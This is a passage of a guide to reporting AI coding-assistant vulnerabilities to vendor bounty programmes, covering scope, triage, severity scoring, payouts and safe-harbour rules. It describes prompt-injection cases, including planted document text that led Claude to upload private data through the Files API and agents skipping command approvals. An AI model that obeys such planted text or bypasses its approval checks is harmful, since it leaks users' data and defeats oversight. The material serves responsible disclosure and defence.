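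Microsoft's bounty programme doesn't normally pay for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker, or for attacks that reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of the model's input. It also excludes cases where a model only pretends to run code. An assistant can print convincing output from a command that never ran, so the conversation alone may not prove that code ran. Finders can still report harmful content through Microsoft's portal by choosing "AI derived harm". Reports of flaws in an OpenAI model go to OpenAI.

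The closest match for Copilot Chat is Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program*, launched in December 2025. It lists VS Code as an eligible product and exempts it from a rule that excludes flaws limited to the local machine. This exemption is important because coding assistants often do their damage there. To qualify, a flaw must have Critical or Important severity and be reproducible on the most recent maintained branch.

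However, the programme doesn't mention Copilot Chat, and it excludes vulnerabilities that rely on "non-default" VS Code extensions. Copilot Chat is therefore covered if Microsoft considers it part of the default product, but probably not if Microsoft considers it an add-on. A finder can help by testing the attack on a fresh installation of VS Code and reporting whether it works without manually installing anything else.

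If the Open Source programme rejects the report, Microsoft may still consider it under its Standard Award Policy. Microsoft also announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) that any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on its online services is now eligible for a bounty, even if no programme covers it and another company wrote the code. A flaw that exposes data held by the service behind Copilot might qualify, but one that changes a file on one developer's laptop probably would not.

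The choice of Microsoft programme probably matters less than it seems, because Microsoft directs finders to the Researcher Portal of its Security Response Center (MSRC) unless a programme gives another procedure. In the rules for a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft told participants not to worry if they weren't sure where a submission belonged, because it would route the report for them.

Reporting to the wrong company can add further delay. Tenable first contacted GitHub about its file-name attack on Copilot Chat on 9 July 2025. GitHub replied that reports had to come through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the security file in its repository directed finders to MSRC. It had taken Tenable four weeks to learn where to send the report that led to the refusal described earlier.

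Despite that refusal, Microsoft has recognised at least one flaw that starts with planted text as a vulnerability. *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* concerns crafted content that made the agent write files outside the folder the user had opened. Microsoft assigned the CVE even though the attack worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval of edits. This is good evidence that Microsoft considers the folder a boundary, although a CVE doesn't show that anyone received a bounty.

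### Anthropic

The current policy for Anthropic's public security bounty dates from 7 May 2026. That day, Anthropic also closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and directed finders to the bounty, so instructions that point to the disclosure programme are out of date.

Anthropic's bounty covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes issues with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. If planted text leads Claude Code to run a command without a required approval, the missing approval is a flaw in code and belongs in the bounty. But the attack also includes a response from the model, so a hurried reader could mistake the report for a content issue.

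Two notes in the policy apply directly to Claude Code. The first covers ways to bypass the permission prompt for commands. Anthropic is working on a broader fix for this class of flaws. It still welcomes reports, but says it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix would resolve them.

The other note covers the mode that accepts file edits automatically, in which Claude Code can change any file in the current folder and other software may then execute one of those files. Anthropic holds the user responsible for this and doesn't consider it a vulnerability. This is compatible with Microsoft's CVE, because Anthropic's note covers only files inside the folder, while Microsoft's flaw let the agent write outside it. A user who accepts edits in advance gives up reviewing them but doesn't necessarily agree to edits everywhere on the machine. A finder should therefore record where the changed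 file was.

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report unless the finder needs to chain several to show the impact. Planted text and a missing approval check can form such a chain, so they belong in the same report. Anthropic may close theoretical or AI-written reports that lack a validated flaw and a working proof of concept. Finders can still report flaws in its GitHub Actions, but Anthropic treats them as non-core unless they affect a core asset. It does the same with flaws in preview and beta features for their first month.

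Anthropic takes jailbreak reports through two separate routes, neither of which suits a report that Claude Code leaked a file. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that make a model break its rules across a wide range of prompts. The programme focuses on those that get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard against harmful answers, and reveal detailed information about biological threats. Finders must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Narrower jailbreaks can be sent to an email address in the security policy.

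### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) instead splits reports between two bounty programmes. On 25 March it opened a Safety bounty alongside its existing Security bounty, for reports of serious risks of abuse or harm that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The Safety programme covers cases in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. These attacks must meet a minimum success rate. Flaws that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions go to the Security programme.

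OpenAI can class an indirect prompt injection as a "safety" issue even when an attacker uses it to steal a victim's file. Anthropic uses the word more for the content of a model's answers. A finder who copies one company's label into a report for the other could send the report to the wrong place.

OpenAI's Safety programme covers its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products". The announcement doesn't name Codex, but its wording seems to cover it, because Codex reads outside text and acts for a user.

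A finder can reasonably choose between the programmes by looking at what caused the harm. If planted text leads Codex to misuse access the user has already granted, the Safety bounty is the better match. If a command escapes the sandbox or runs without an approval that the settings require, the product has exceeded its permissions, so the Security bounty is a better first choice. Choosing the wrong programme needn't disqualify a report, since the two teams triage Safety submissions together and may move them between the programmes.

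The Safety programme excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for jailbreaks involving particular harms, including biological ones. It may also consider an unlisted flaw if the flaw could lead directly to user harm and a specific step would fix it. This helps a finder who can point to a missing check.

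### Google

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The new programme took over AI issues that Google's programme for abuse had handled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

News reports seem to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injections as covered. The most likely explanation is that Google excludes prompt injection as a finding in itself but accepts attacks that use it to cause a listed harm. These harms include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without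 the user's approval, and persistently manipulating the victim's AI environment.

Google asks people who find content problems to report them through the feedback functions in its products, and to include the model and the context. These details partly address a problem from the first year of Google's AI bounties, when staff sometimes couldn't reproduce an issue even from a well-written report with a video. Finders had also asked Google to expand the programme's scope, particularly to include jailbreaks. Google promised only to reconsider, and in 2025 it continued to exclude them.

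Google's programme divides products into flagship, standard and other. Jules, a Google coding agent, is in the standard group with AI Studio. Neither news report mentions Gemini CLI or Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. The "other" group covers further AI integrations in Google products, with some exceptions, so Gemini CLI may belong there. The groups mainly affect rewards, which a single Google panel decides, so a researcher who doesn't know a product's group can still report to Google.

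Google considers reports about Antigravity but keeps a separate list of known issues for the product. A finder should read that list before starting a report.

### Cursor, Windsurf and reports to 0DIN

Cursor and Windsurf are AI code editors that can use other companies' models. A flaw in either editor's approval checks should go first to that editor's maker, through its published security contact.

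One vendor's code may also be inside another vendor's product, so reporting a flaw to the right company may not protect the other vendor's users. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Google later licensed Windsurf's code and built Antigravity on it. Rehberger reports in his post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Antigravity still had vulnerabilities he had disclosed to Windsurf.

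Researchers can also report flaws to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for other companies' AI products. Its *Program Scope* requires an app flaw to let an attacker read, write or execute something through the product without authorisation. Stealing an API key counts as a read violation, changing a file as a write violation, and running a command as an execute violation. 0DIN handles attacks that affect only the model's output under separate rules for models.

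0DIN's app list includes Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Amazon's coding assistant Kiro, but not Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. It lists a Microsoft product only as "CoPilot", so a finder should ask 0DIN whether that includes GitHub Copilot.

0DIN's categories are easier to apply than most vendors' rules because they don't depend on whether the vendor calls something safety or security. But sending a finding to 0DIN tells a third party about it. Google, for instance, rewards only finders who give it time to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. A finder who wants to use both programmes should compare their terms before submitting to either.

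### Duplicates and known issues

Finders usually take "duplicate" to mean that somebody else reported the same flaw earlier. Vendors also close reports because they found the flaw themselves or are already fixing a wider problem.

Anthropic rewards the first report it receives if it can fully reproduce the finding, so it may reward a complete report over an earlier one with missing steps. It pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

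Anthropic's note about the permission prompt allows Anthropic to close two bypasses as duplicates of its repair project even if different mistakes in the code cause them. The May 2026 policy gives no date for completing the repair. If a bypass still works after the repair, the reason for closing the report no longer applies, and the finder has good grounds to resubmit it with the new version number.

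Finders can't easily check whether a vendor already knew about a flaw. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages, in which a malicious site obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the flaw internally. It later fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it had fetched. Anthropic may well have found the flaw first, but its published rule about duplicates mentions only earlier reports, so a finder couldn't have predicted from it that Anthropic would refuse a bounty.

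Microsoft's Copilot programme excludes flaws that Microsoft or the wider security community already knows about. It also excludes patterns for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations", but does not list them. Anthropic does tell finders which class of flaw it is repairing.

Willison noted that Google's public list of known issues for Antigravity included data theft and code execution through prompt injection, which made reports about them ineligible for rewards. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes an exception in the list, under which Google wants a report if the attack works while automatic execution of terminal commands is off.

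Even when a vendor publishes a list of known issues, a finder may disagree that a report matches one of them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reported that planted text could trigger tool calls in Antigravity by imitating part of the system prompt. Google called this expected behaviour or a known issue and linked to an entry about leaking data through image addresses, but the finder thought the impact was somewhat different. A useful test is whether the repair planned for the known issue would also stop the reported attack. If it wouldn't, the vendor has matched the reports because both use prompt injection and may have missed a separate fault.

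### The Files API report

Rehberger's report about Claude shows how a triager can mistake a security flaw for a content issue. In October 2025, Claude could run code in a sandbox with limited network access. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but it also allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's services.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker planted instructions in a document that the victim asked Claude to analyse. Claude then collected private data, such as a past conversation, and uploaded it through the Files API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer because it went to an approved address, even though the account was not the victim's.

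Rehberger reported the attack through HackerOne on 25 October. About an hour later, the report was closed as a model safety issue, which was explicitly out of scope. Rehberger objected that the fault lay in the default network settings and published his account. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data-theft vulnerabilities of this kind were in scope and that the report should have stayed open, and blamed a problem in its process. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic told him this after he had published.

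The mistake is understandable, because the attack did depend on Claude following the wrong instructions. But Rehberger had proposed a fix that didn't require changing the model. The sandbox could let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Even a completely misled model then couldn't have sent the data to an attacker by this route. Proposing such a fix shows a triager why the report belongs with the security team.

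By accepting the report as in scope, Anthropic implicitly agreed that a general warning didn't rule out a report about a specific way to steal data. Its public documentation already warned that Claude might send information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. Rehberger argued that users might still reasonably assume the default setting was safe.

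After that decision, PromptArmor, an AI security company, demonstrated a similar theft through the Files API in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Anthropic's May 2026 policy still has no category for prompt injection, so a finder can't rely on a category name to prevent the same misunderstanding.

### Routing one finding

Suppose a finder plants text in an issue in a test project and asks Copilot Chat in VS Code to work on the issue. The assistant sends a private file from the developer's machine to an outside website without getting the confirmation the product requires. The finder could route the report as follows.

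1. Describe the effect before the technique. "A stranger's issue caused the assistant to send out a private file without asking" is clearer than "Copilot is vulnerable to prompt injection". If the only effect were a misleading summary, the vendor's feedback or safety channel would be the better destination.

2. Identify the software that failed and the company that maintains it. Copilot Chat sent the file in this case, so the report goes to Microsoft, even if another company supplied the model. The same failure in the Copilot CLI would go to GitHub. If an MCP server had returned data that the user's token didn't cover, the report would go to the server's maintainer.

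3. Read the current scope page and the security file in the product's repository, and save a dated copy of both. The date can matter later. Anthropic, for example, applies the policy that was in force when the finder disclosed the vulnerability.

4. Explain how the effect meets that programme's rules. For Microsoft, the finder should state that the attack harms someone other than the attacker and works in VS Code's default installation, if testing confirms it. A report to GitHub would emphasise the missing confirmation, and a report to OpenAI would emphasise that a third party hijacked the user's agent.

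5. Check the vendor's known issues and repeat the test on the latest version. If an existing entry looks similar, the report should explain which setting or part of the code is different.

6. Submit one report through the MSRC portal. The opening lines should identify the attacker, the victim, the missing confirmation and a software change that would stop the attack. The finder can suggest the Open Source bounty and ask Microsoft to move the report if another programme fits better.

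7. If Microsoft closes the report as a content issue, reply in the same thread and point to the missing confirmation. If it says that another company is responsible, ask which component that company controls and whether the finder may share the details. Some vendors restrict this. Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may, although they remain free to report similar flaws in other companies' products.

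## How severity and payment are decided

When a vendor accepts a report, its staff decide how serious the flaw is, how soon to fix it and what to pay the finder. A flaw they rate as serious may still get a slow fix or a small payment.

Technical severity describes what an attacker could do with the flaw and how easily. Priority is the repair's place in the vendor's queue, which can also depend on how many people use the feature or how hard the repair is. Microsoft links the two for its online services, saying it always prioritises Important and Critical issues. A vendor can change the award without changing its assessment of the flaw. A finder who reported a critical flaw to GitHub on 26 July 2026 could expect at least $20,000. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the public programme pays a fixed $10,000 for a critical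 flaw reported a day later.

A vendor may also fix a flaw and pay nothing, as Anthropic did with the web-page attack that Willison described. A finder who objects to an outcome should therefore say whether they dispute the severity, the delay or the payment.

### Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems

Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI systems that rates a prompt injection by what the attacker achieves. An injection is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click once, the rating drops to Important.

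Microsoft gives no severity rating to injections that only influence the model's output. It labels them "Content-related issue" instead and assesses them separately under its principles for responsible AI. It treats stealing a system prompt as out of scope, even if the prompt is confidential. It rates extracting another user's input as Important if the input is confidential and Low if it isn't.

The scale is hard to apply to coding assistants because a developer always does something, if only starting the assistant and giving it a task. Microsoft offers little guidance beyond the phrases "zero click" and "one or more clicks". Approving a command clearly counts as interaction. It is less clear whether asking for a summary of open issues counts, since the developer would have done that anyway. A finder can help by listing every action the user took and marking those needed only for the attack.

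Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but does not say how much this counts. Microsoft (2023) introduced the scale as an addition to its existing categories, which already covered many flaws in AI systems. A coding error in an AI product can therefore fall under an older category, which can affect the award.

Other organisations rate the same effects differently. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run bounty programmes, rates a leak of an assistant's hidden system prompt as High, with an example payment of $5,000, and a leak of a non-sensitive prompt as Low, with an example payment of $500. Microsoft's Copilot programme typically pays nothing for either, so a finder who calls a flaw "High" should say whose scale they are using.

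### The CVSS score of CVE-2025-59536

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard formula that turns a flaw's properties into a score from 0 to 10. Positive Technologies used version 3.1 to score CVE-2025-59536, the Claude Code flaw that ran a project's code before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each setting has a fixed number:

| Property | Setting for this flaw | Number |
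|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for each | 0.56 each |

A further setting, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. Here it is "unchanged", which selects the simpler version of the formula:

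Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The impact and exploitability subscores add up to 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, giving 8.8. If the attack needed no user interaction, the value for that metric would be 0.85 instead of 0.62, raising exploitability to 3.89 and the overall score to 9.8. That change alone would move the flaw from High to Critical, which starts at 9.0.

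CVE-2025-59536 would still score 8.8 if the attack had also needed the user to click "trust". The code ran before anyone could click, but Positive Technologies had already counted starting Claude Code in an untrusted folder as user interaction, and CVSS 3.1 records interaction only as "none" or "required". The click matters much more to whether the vendor accepts that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 but declined TrustFall, which ran code after the click.

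CVSS 4.0 divides required user interaction into passive and active, so a scorer could distinguish opening a folder from accepting a warning. A rating of "none" for interaction is most plausible when a CI pipeline starts the assistant automatically. Even then, a high severity rating isn't certain, since Anthropic rated the Claude Code Action flaw medium.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

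CVSS has no setting for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high" and is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. This doesn't affect the score for CVE-2025-59536, because the flaw was in the harness and didn't depend on a model's choices. But suppose planted text gets an assistant to run a command without approval in 3 runs out of 20. Choosing "high" in the calculation above would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.5. An attack that worked in 15 runs out of 20 could get the same score.

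An attack with a low success rate may still affect many developers. If planted text with a 15% success rate reaches a hundred developers, about fifteen of them will run the attacker's command. A finder should therefore report the success rate alongside the CVSS score and explain the choice of attack complexity rating, rather than try to make the score reflect the rate.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS, a separate score for AI agents. OWASP argues that CVSS is insufficient for AI systems, partly because attackers can manipulate a model through crafted inputs and its behaviour can change with retraining or a different prompt.

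Under version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring document, the scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, then rates the agent on ten factors that could amplify the harm. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a short summary of an earlier draft, lists autonomy, tool use and non-determinism among the factors.

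This scores unpredictability as a property of the agent, which is different from a finder's success rate with one attack. An agent that behaves erratically gives its owner more to worry about in general, but a particular attacker may find it harder to exploit. OWASP also includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. Ratings such as "some" and "much" have an order but no exact distance between them, so a decimal score calculated from them looks more precise than it is.

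OWASP announced version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It had expected to release version 1.0 during 2026, and it says the current document will need updates. Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules refer to Microsoft's own severity scales, so an AIVSS score probably won't affect the award, but it may help a finder explain why an agent's access makes a flaw worse.

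### What the programmes pay

Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security awards in November 2026. GitHub (2026) lowered the awards in its public programme and reserved its highest awards for an invited group. The table lists published awards, with Google's taken from SecurityWeek and TechRadar.

| Programme | Awards |
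|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | $250 to $30,000, by type of flaw, severity and report quality |
| Google AI programme | Up to $20,000 for flagship products and $15,000 for standard ones such as Jules; up to $30,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic security bounty | Policy sets no amounts by severity; $100 for certain reports |
| OpenAI Security bounty | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, including Codex; up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses |
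| OpenAI Safety bounty | Up to $7,500 |
| GitHub, public programme | Low $250; medium $2,000; high $5,000; critical $10,000 |
| GitHub, invited researchers | Low $1,000; medium $7,500; high $20,000; critical $30,000 or more |
| 0DIN, rules for apps | Read violation $1,000 to $5,000; write $2,500 to $7,500; execute $5,000 to $15,000 |

Microsoft's awards are for the consumer Copilot products, so a flaw in Copilot Chat for VS Code may earn a different amount.

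At GitHub, the award depends on who reports the flaw. A critical finding earns a newcomer $10,000 and an invited researcher at least $30,000. Researchers can qualify for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. The Hacker News notes that GitHub hasn't said how long researchers have to reach these totals, or whether reaching them guarantees an invitation. GitHub may send merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings without significant security impact, according to daily.dev's summary of an earlier announcement.

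Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. In 2025, it reworded a misleading trust prompt. If it counted a similar rewording as a documentation change today, the finder of a high-severity flaw might receive $100. Anthropic doesn't define "documentation" in the policy, so the finder could argue that a prompt is part of the product.

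Awards for jailbreaks show how much payment depends on what a vendor wants people to look for. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in its biology programme, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a 2025 programme. Both amounts are more than the maximum 0DIN pays for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a victim's machine through a coding assistant.

### Why the label can matter more than the effect

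Microsoft sets its Copilot awards by type of flaw as well as severity. Suppose that a planted document gets Copilot to send a user's private data to an attacker, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft's AI scale makes this Critical. The finder could describe the flaw as manipulation of the model, as a leak of information or as a failure of access control. If the attack also ran the attacker's code, it might count as code injection. These are the awards for Critical flaws:

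| Type of flaw | High-quality report | Medium-quality report | Low-quality report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Microsoft pays more for a poor report of critical code injection than for an excellent report of critical inference manipulation, although both flaws have the same severity. It may be willing to pay more for a flaw that an engineer can fix permanently. But a user whose data is leaked to a stranger is harmed just as much when the attack goes through the model.

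When a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. A report that shows both inference manipulation and code injection could earn $30,000 for the code injection, but not another $8,000 for the inference manipulation. The finder should still describe both parts, because leaving out the code injection could reduce the award to $8,000. The label has to be accurate, though, and text that only changes a model's answer isn't code injection.

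Under a similar rule, Google pays the highest reward available across its abuse and security tables, so a finder shouldn't lose money by choosing the wrong table.

Payments can differ just as much between OpenAI's programmes. SecurityWeek lists Codex as covered by the Safety bounty, which pays at most $7,500. If the finder can show that Codex also escaped its sandbox, the Security programme may pay four times as much for a critical flaw, before bonuses.

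### What a better report is worth

For critical inference manipulation, Microsoft pays four times as much for a high-quality report as for a low-quality one. Google adds bonuses for quality and novelty. GitHub found that payment ranges left researchers uncertain and made extra work for its staff, so it replaced them with fixed sums, though it can still add a bonus. Anthropic pays nothing if a report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw.

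OpenAI multiplies the base award for a high-quality Security report. It told researchers that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and understand the impact. OpenAI also pays loyalty bonuses in five tiers, so two people with equally good reports may receive different amounts. In the Safety programme, the top award requires a high-severity issue that is consistently reproducible, and clear steps to fix or reduce it. An attack's success rate can therefore affect the award, even though CVSS does not include it.

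A finder already waiting for a decision may get a different rate from the one now published. GitHub applies its old, higher rates to reports made before 27 July 2026. OpenAI applies its new, higher rates to reports it hasn't yet paid for, and will top up bounties from the 30 days before the increase.

### Paying for impact when many products share a flaw

An award based on impact encourages finders to look for missing checks that engineers can fix, instead of submitting variations of one trick, which AI tools now make very easy to write. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now sees 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. For safety issues, where many prompts can trigger the same problem, HackerOne suggests the compromise of a fixed sum for each severity level, such as $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood.

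The objection to paying by impact is that it underpays people who find a weakness common to many products. For example, the discovery that project files can approve their own MCP servers is useful to every company whose assistant allows it. But the finder must demonstrate harm in each product separately, and any vendor may reply that the behaviour is known or intended, as Anthropic did with TrustFall.

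The objection is weaker if each vendor made its own mistake and accepts responsibility for it. The finder can then collect several awards for variations on one idea, and may earn more than someone who found a flaw in a single product. The objection is much stronger if the fault is in a component that many products use, because each vendor can say someone else is responsible.

Two programmes that paid for flaws in shared software have restricted new reports. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. Rewards for reports already in its queue range from $68 to $2,257, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Google paused product reports to its open-source programme on 1 October after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according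 to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

Microsoft now accepts reports about third-party and open-source code that affects its services. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the change brought in more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards that Microsoft wouldn't previously have paid, about 4% of the $20 million it awarded over the year. The finder still has to show an effect on Microsoft's own services, so the award doesn't reflect what the discovery is worth to other companies. Anthropic pays much less for vulnerabilities that a third party fixes. If it coordinates the report, the finder may receive $100.

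## Testing safely and building the proof of concept

Most bounty programmes ask for proof that a flaw causes harm, but a careless test can expose someone else's data or break the programme's rules. A tester should therefore check what the vendor permits before planting any text.

### What testers may do

Much prompt-level testing happens on the tester's own computer, in a project they wrote. But the assistant sends prompts to a vendor's servers and may use other companies' tools, so the tester doesn't own every system the test involves.

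Microsoft encourages people to try to break out of its AI systems' boundaries, including by getting around system prompt restrictions, but they must use their own accounts or systems they have explicit permission to test.

Anthropic forbids any attack that would compromise an account other than the tester's own. To show that one user can reach another's data, a tester can open two accounts and use one as the attacker and the other as the victim. Microsoft recommends test accounts for this purpose.

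Some vendors want testers to identify themselves. Anthropic requires participants in its bounty to register accounts with the "@wearehackerone.com" email alias that HackerOne gives them. They must also add an "X-HackerOne-Handle" header, a labelled line containing their HackerOne username, to their web requests. In Claude Code, the harness sends the requests, so testers have to configure it to add the header. Microsoft asks Copilot testers to include "MSOBB" in their account name where possible. These marks help staff match a report to the traffic it describes, but they don't guarantee that the test can continue. Microsoft may interrupt an attack in progress even if it is part of a valid test.

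Testers have to stop once they have proved the flaw. Anthropic allows no more exploitation than is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. Microsoft bans anything beyond the initial proof of concept, such as exploring internal files, collecting secrets or running more code. If planted text makes an assistant in a vendor's cloud run one harmless command without approval, running a second command to look around would break Microsoft's rule, even if it changed nothing. A tester can easily break the rule by accident, because an agent may keep working after the planted text has succeeded. The tester should give the agent a small task, watch it, and end the session as soon as the effect appears.

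Microsoft also forbids testers to use credentials that aren't their own, including ones that have already leaked publicly. If an assistant prints what looks like a stranger's API key, the tester can't check whether it works but should report it. Anyone who accidentally reaches data they have no right to must stop, notify MSRC, delete the data and mention the access in their report. Anthropic likewise forbids testers to keep such data. The session log and screenshots may contain copies, so the tester needs to check those too.

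OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with the terms of service of any third parties involved. A tester can check how Codex handles hostile text from a project-management service without involving that company, by writing a small MCP server that returns similar text and running it on their own machine. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover systems that a third party operates, even if they are under an Anthropic domain.

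### What safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes two US laws that make researchers want one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. An AI company could try to use either law against someone who used its model in an unintended way, although the legal analysis of attacks on models is complicated.

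Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* address both laws. Microsoft treats research that follows its policy as authorised, waives copyright claims over circumvention, and promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations. It also waives its other site policies where they conflict with permitted research. But Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and it gives significant weight to whether the researcher contacted the company beforehand. A tester in doubt should therefore ask first and keep the reply.

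Anthropic makes a shorter promise not to take legal action over research if, in its "sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta for similar wording in 2024, arguing that the most important condition of a safe harbour is that the company isn't the only judge of good faith. Anthropic kept the wording in its May 2026 policy. It generally presumes good faith in anyone who follows its listed rules, which should reassure a careful tester, but it still decides whether a researcher is protected, even when it may have reason to dislike the finding.

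It is also unclear how far Anthropic's policies protect people who test through prompts. The February 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", while the newer bounty policy covers infrastructure and code. Someone who plants text to see whether Claude Code will skip an approval is testing the model adversarially to find a flaw in code. The bounty's safe harbour probably covers this, since Anthropic has accepted reports of such flaws. It is less likely to cover someone who only wants to see which instructions the model will obey. Testers can easily show their purpose with a dated test plan that names the security boundary under test.

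HackerOne (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty with a safe harbour for AI research, announced on 20 January. It covers work such as probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures, while the company's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers traditional security research. Organisations that adopt the AI safe harbour promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

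HackerOne sides with researchers on who should judge good faith. It advises organisations not to decide unilaterally whether a researcher acted in good faith or withdraw protection retroactively, and says both sides should look to common best practice if they disagree. It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and co-authors, among the recommendations the AI safe harbour aligns with.

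HackerOne turns on its Gold Standard safe harbour by default for new programmes, but each organisation has to choose the AI safe harbour, so a vendor on HackerOne may not have adopted it. A badge on the programme's page shows which ones apply. Adopting a safe harbour doesn't change the programme's scope, so legally protected research can still earn nothing.

### Other companies, prosecutors and account bans

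A vendor cannot waive another company's right to sue. *Safe Harbor*, a standard template from the disclose.io project, limits its protection to legal claims that the participating organisation controls. This matters for coding assistants because one request may involve several companies. A test of Copilot Chat can use Microsoft's extension, a GitHub account and a model from a third company. GitHub has its own reporting process, which Microsoft excludes from its testing rules.

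Microsoft offers some help with third parties. Before it shares a report's contents with an affected company, it tells the finder and obtains that company's written commitment not to take legal action. It won't reveal the finder's identity without their written permission. If a third party takes legal action anyway, Microsoft will take steps to make it known that the research complied with its policy, but it won't pay for the finder's defence. These measures help a finder whose report reaches another company through Microsoft, but they do little if that company notices the test first.

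A vendor's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors either because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, it protects against civil but not criminal liability. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne's AI framework is meant to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI systems. But testers in other countries have to consider their own laws, and Anthropic requires testers to comply with all laws that apply to them.

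A vendor can also suspend a tester's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a second commitment, a technical safe harbour, to protect researchers' accounts. They know of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. The artist received no warning or explanation, and the lost subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars.

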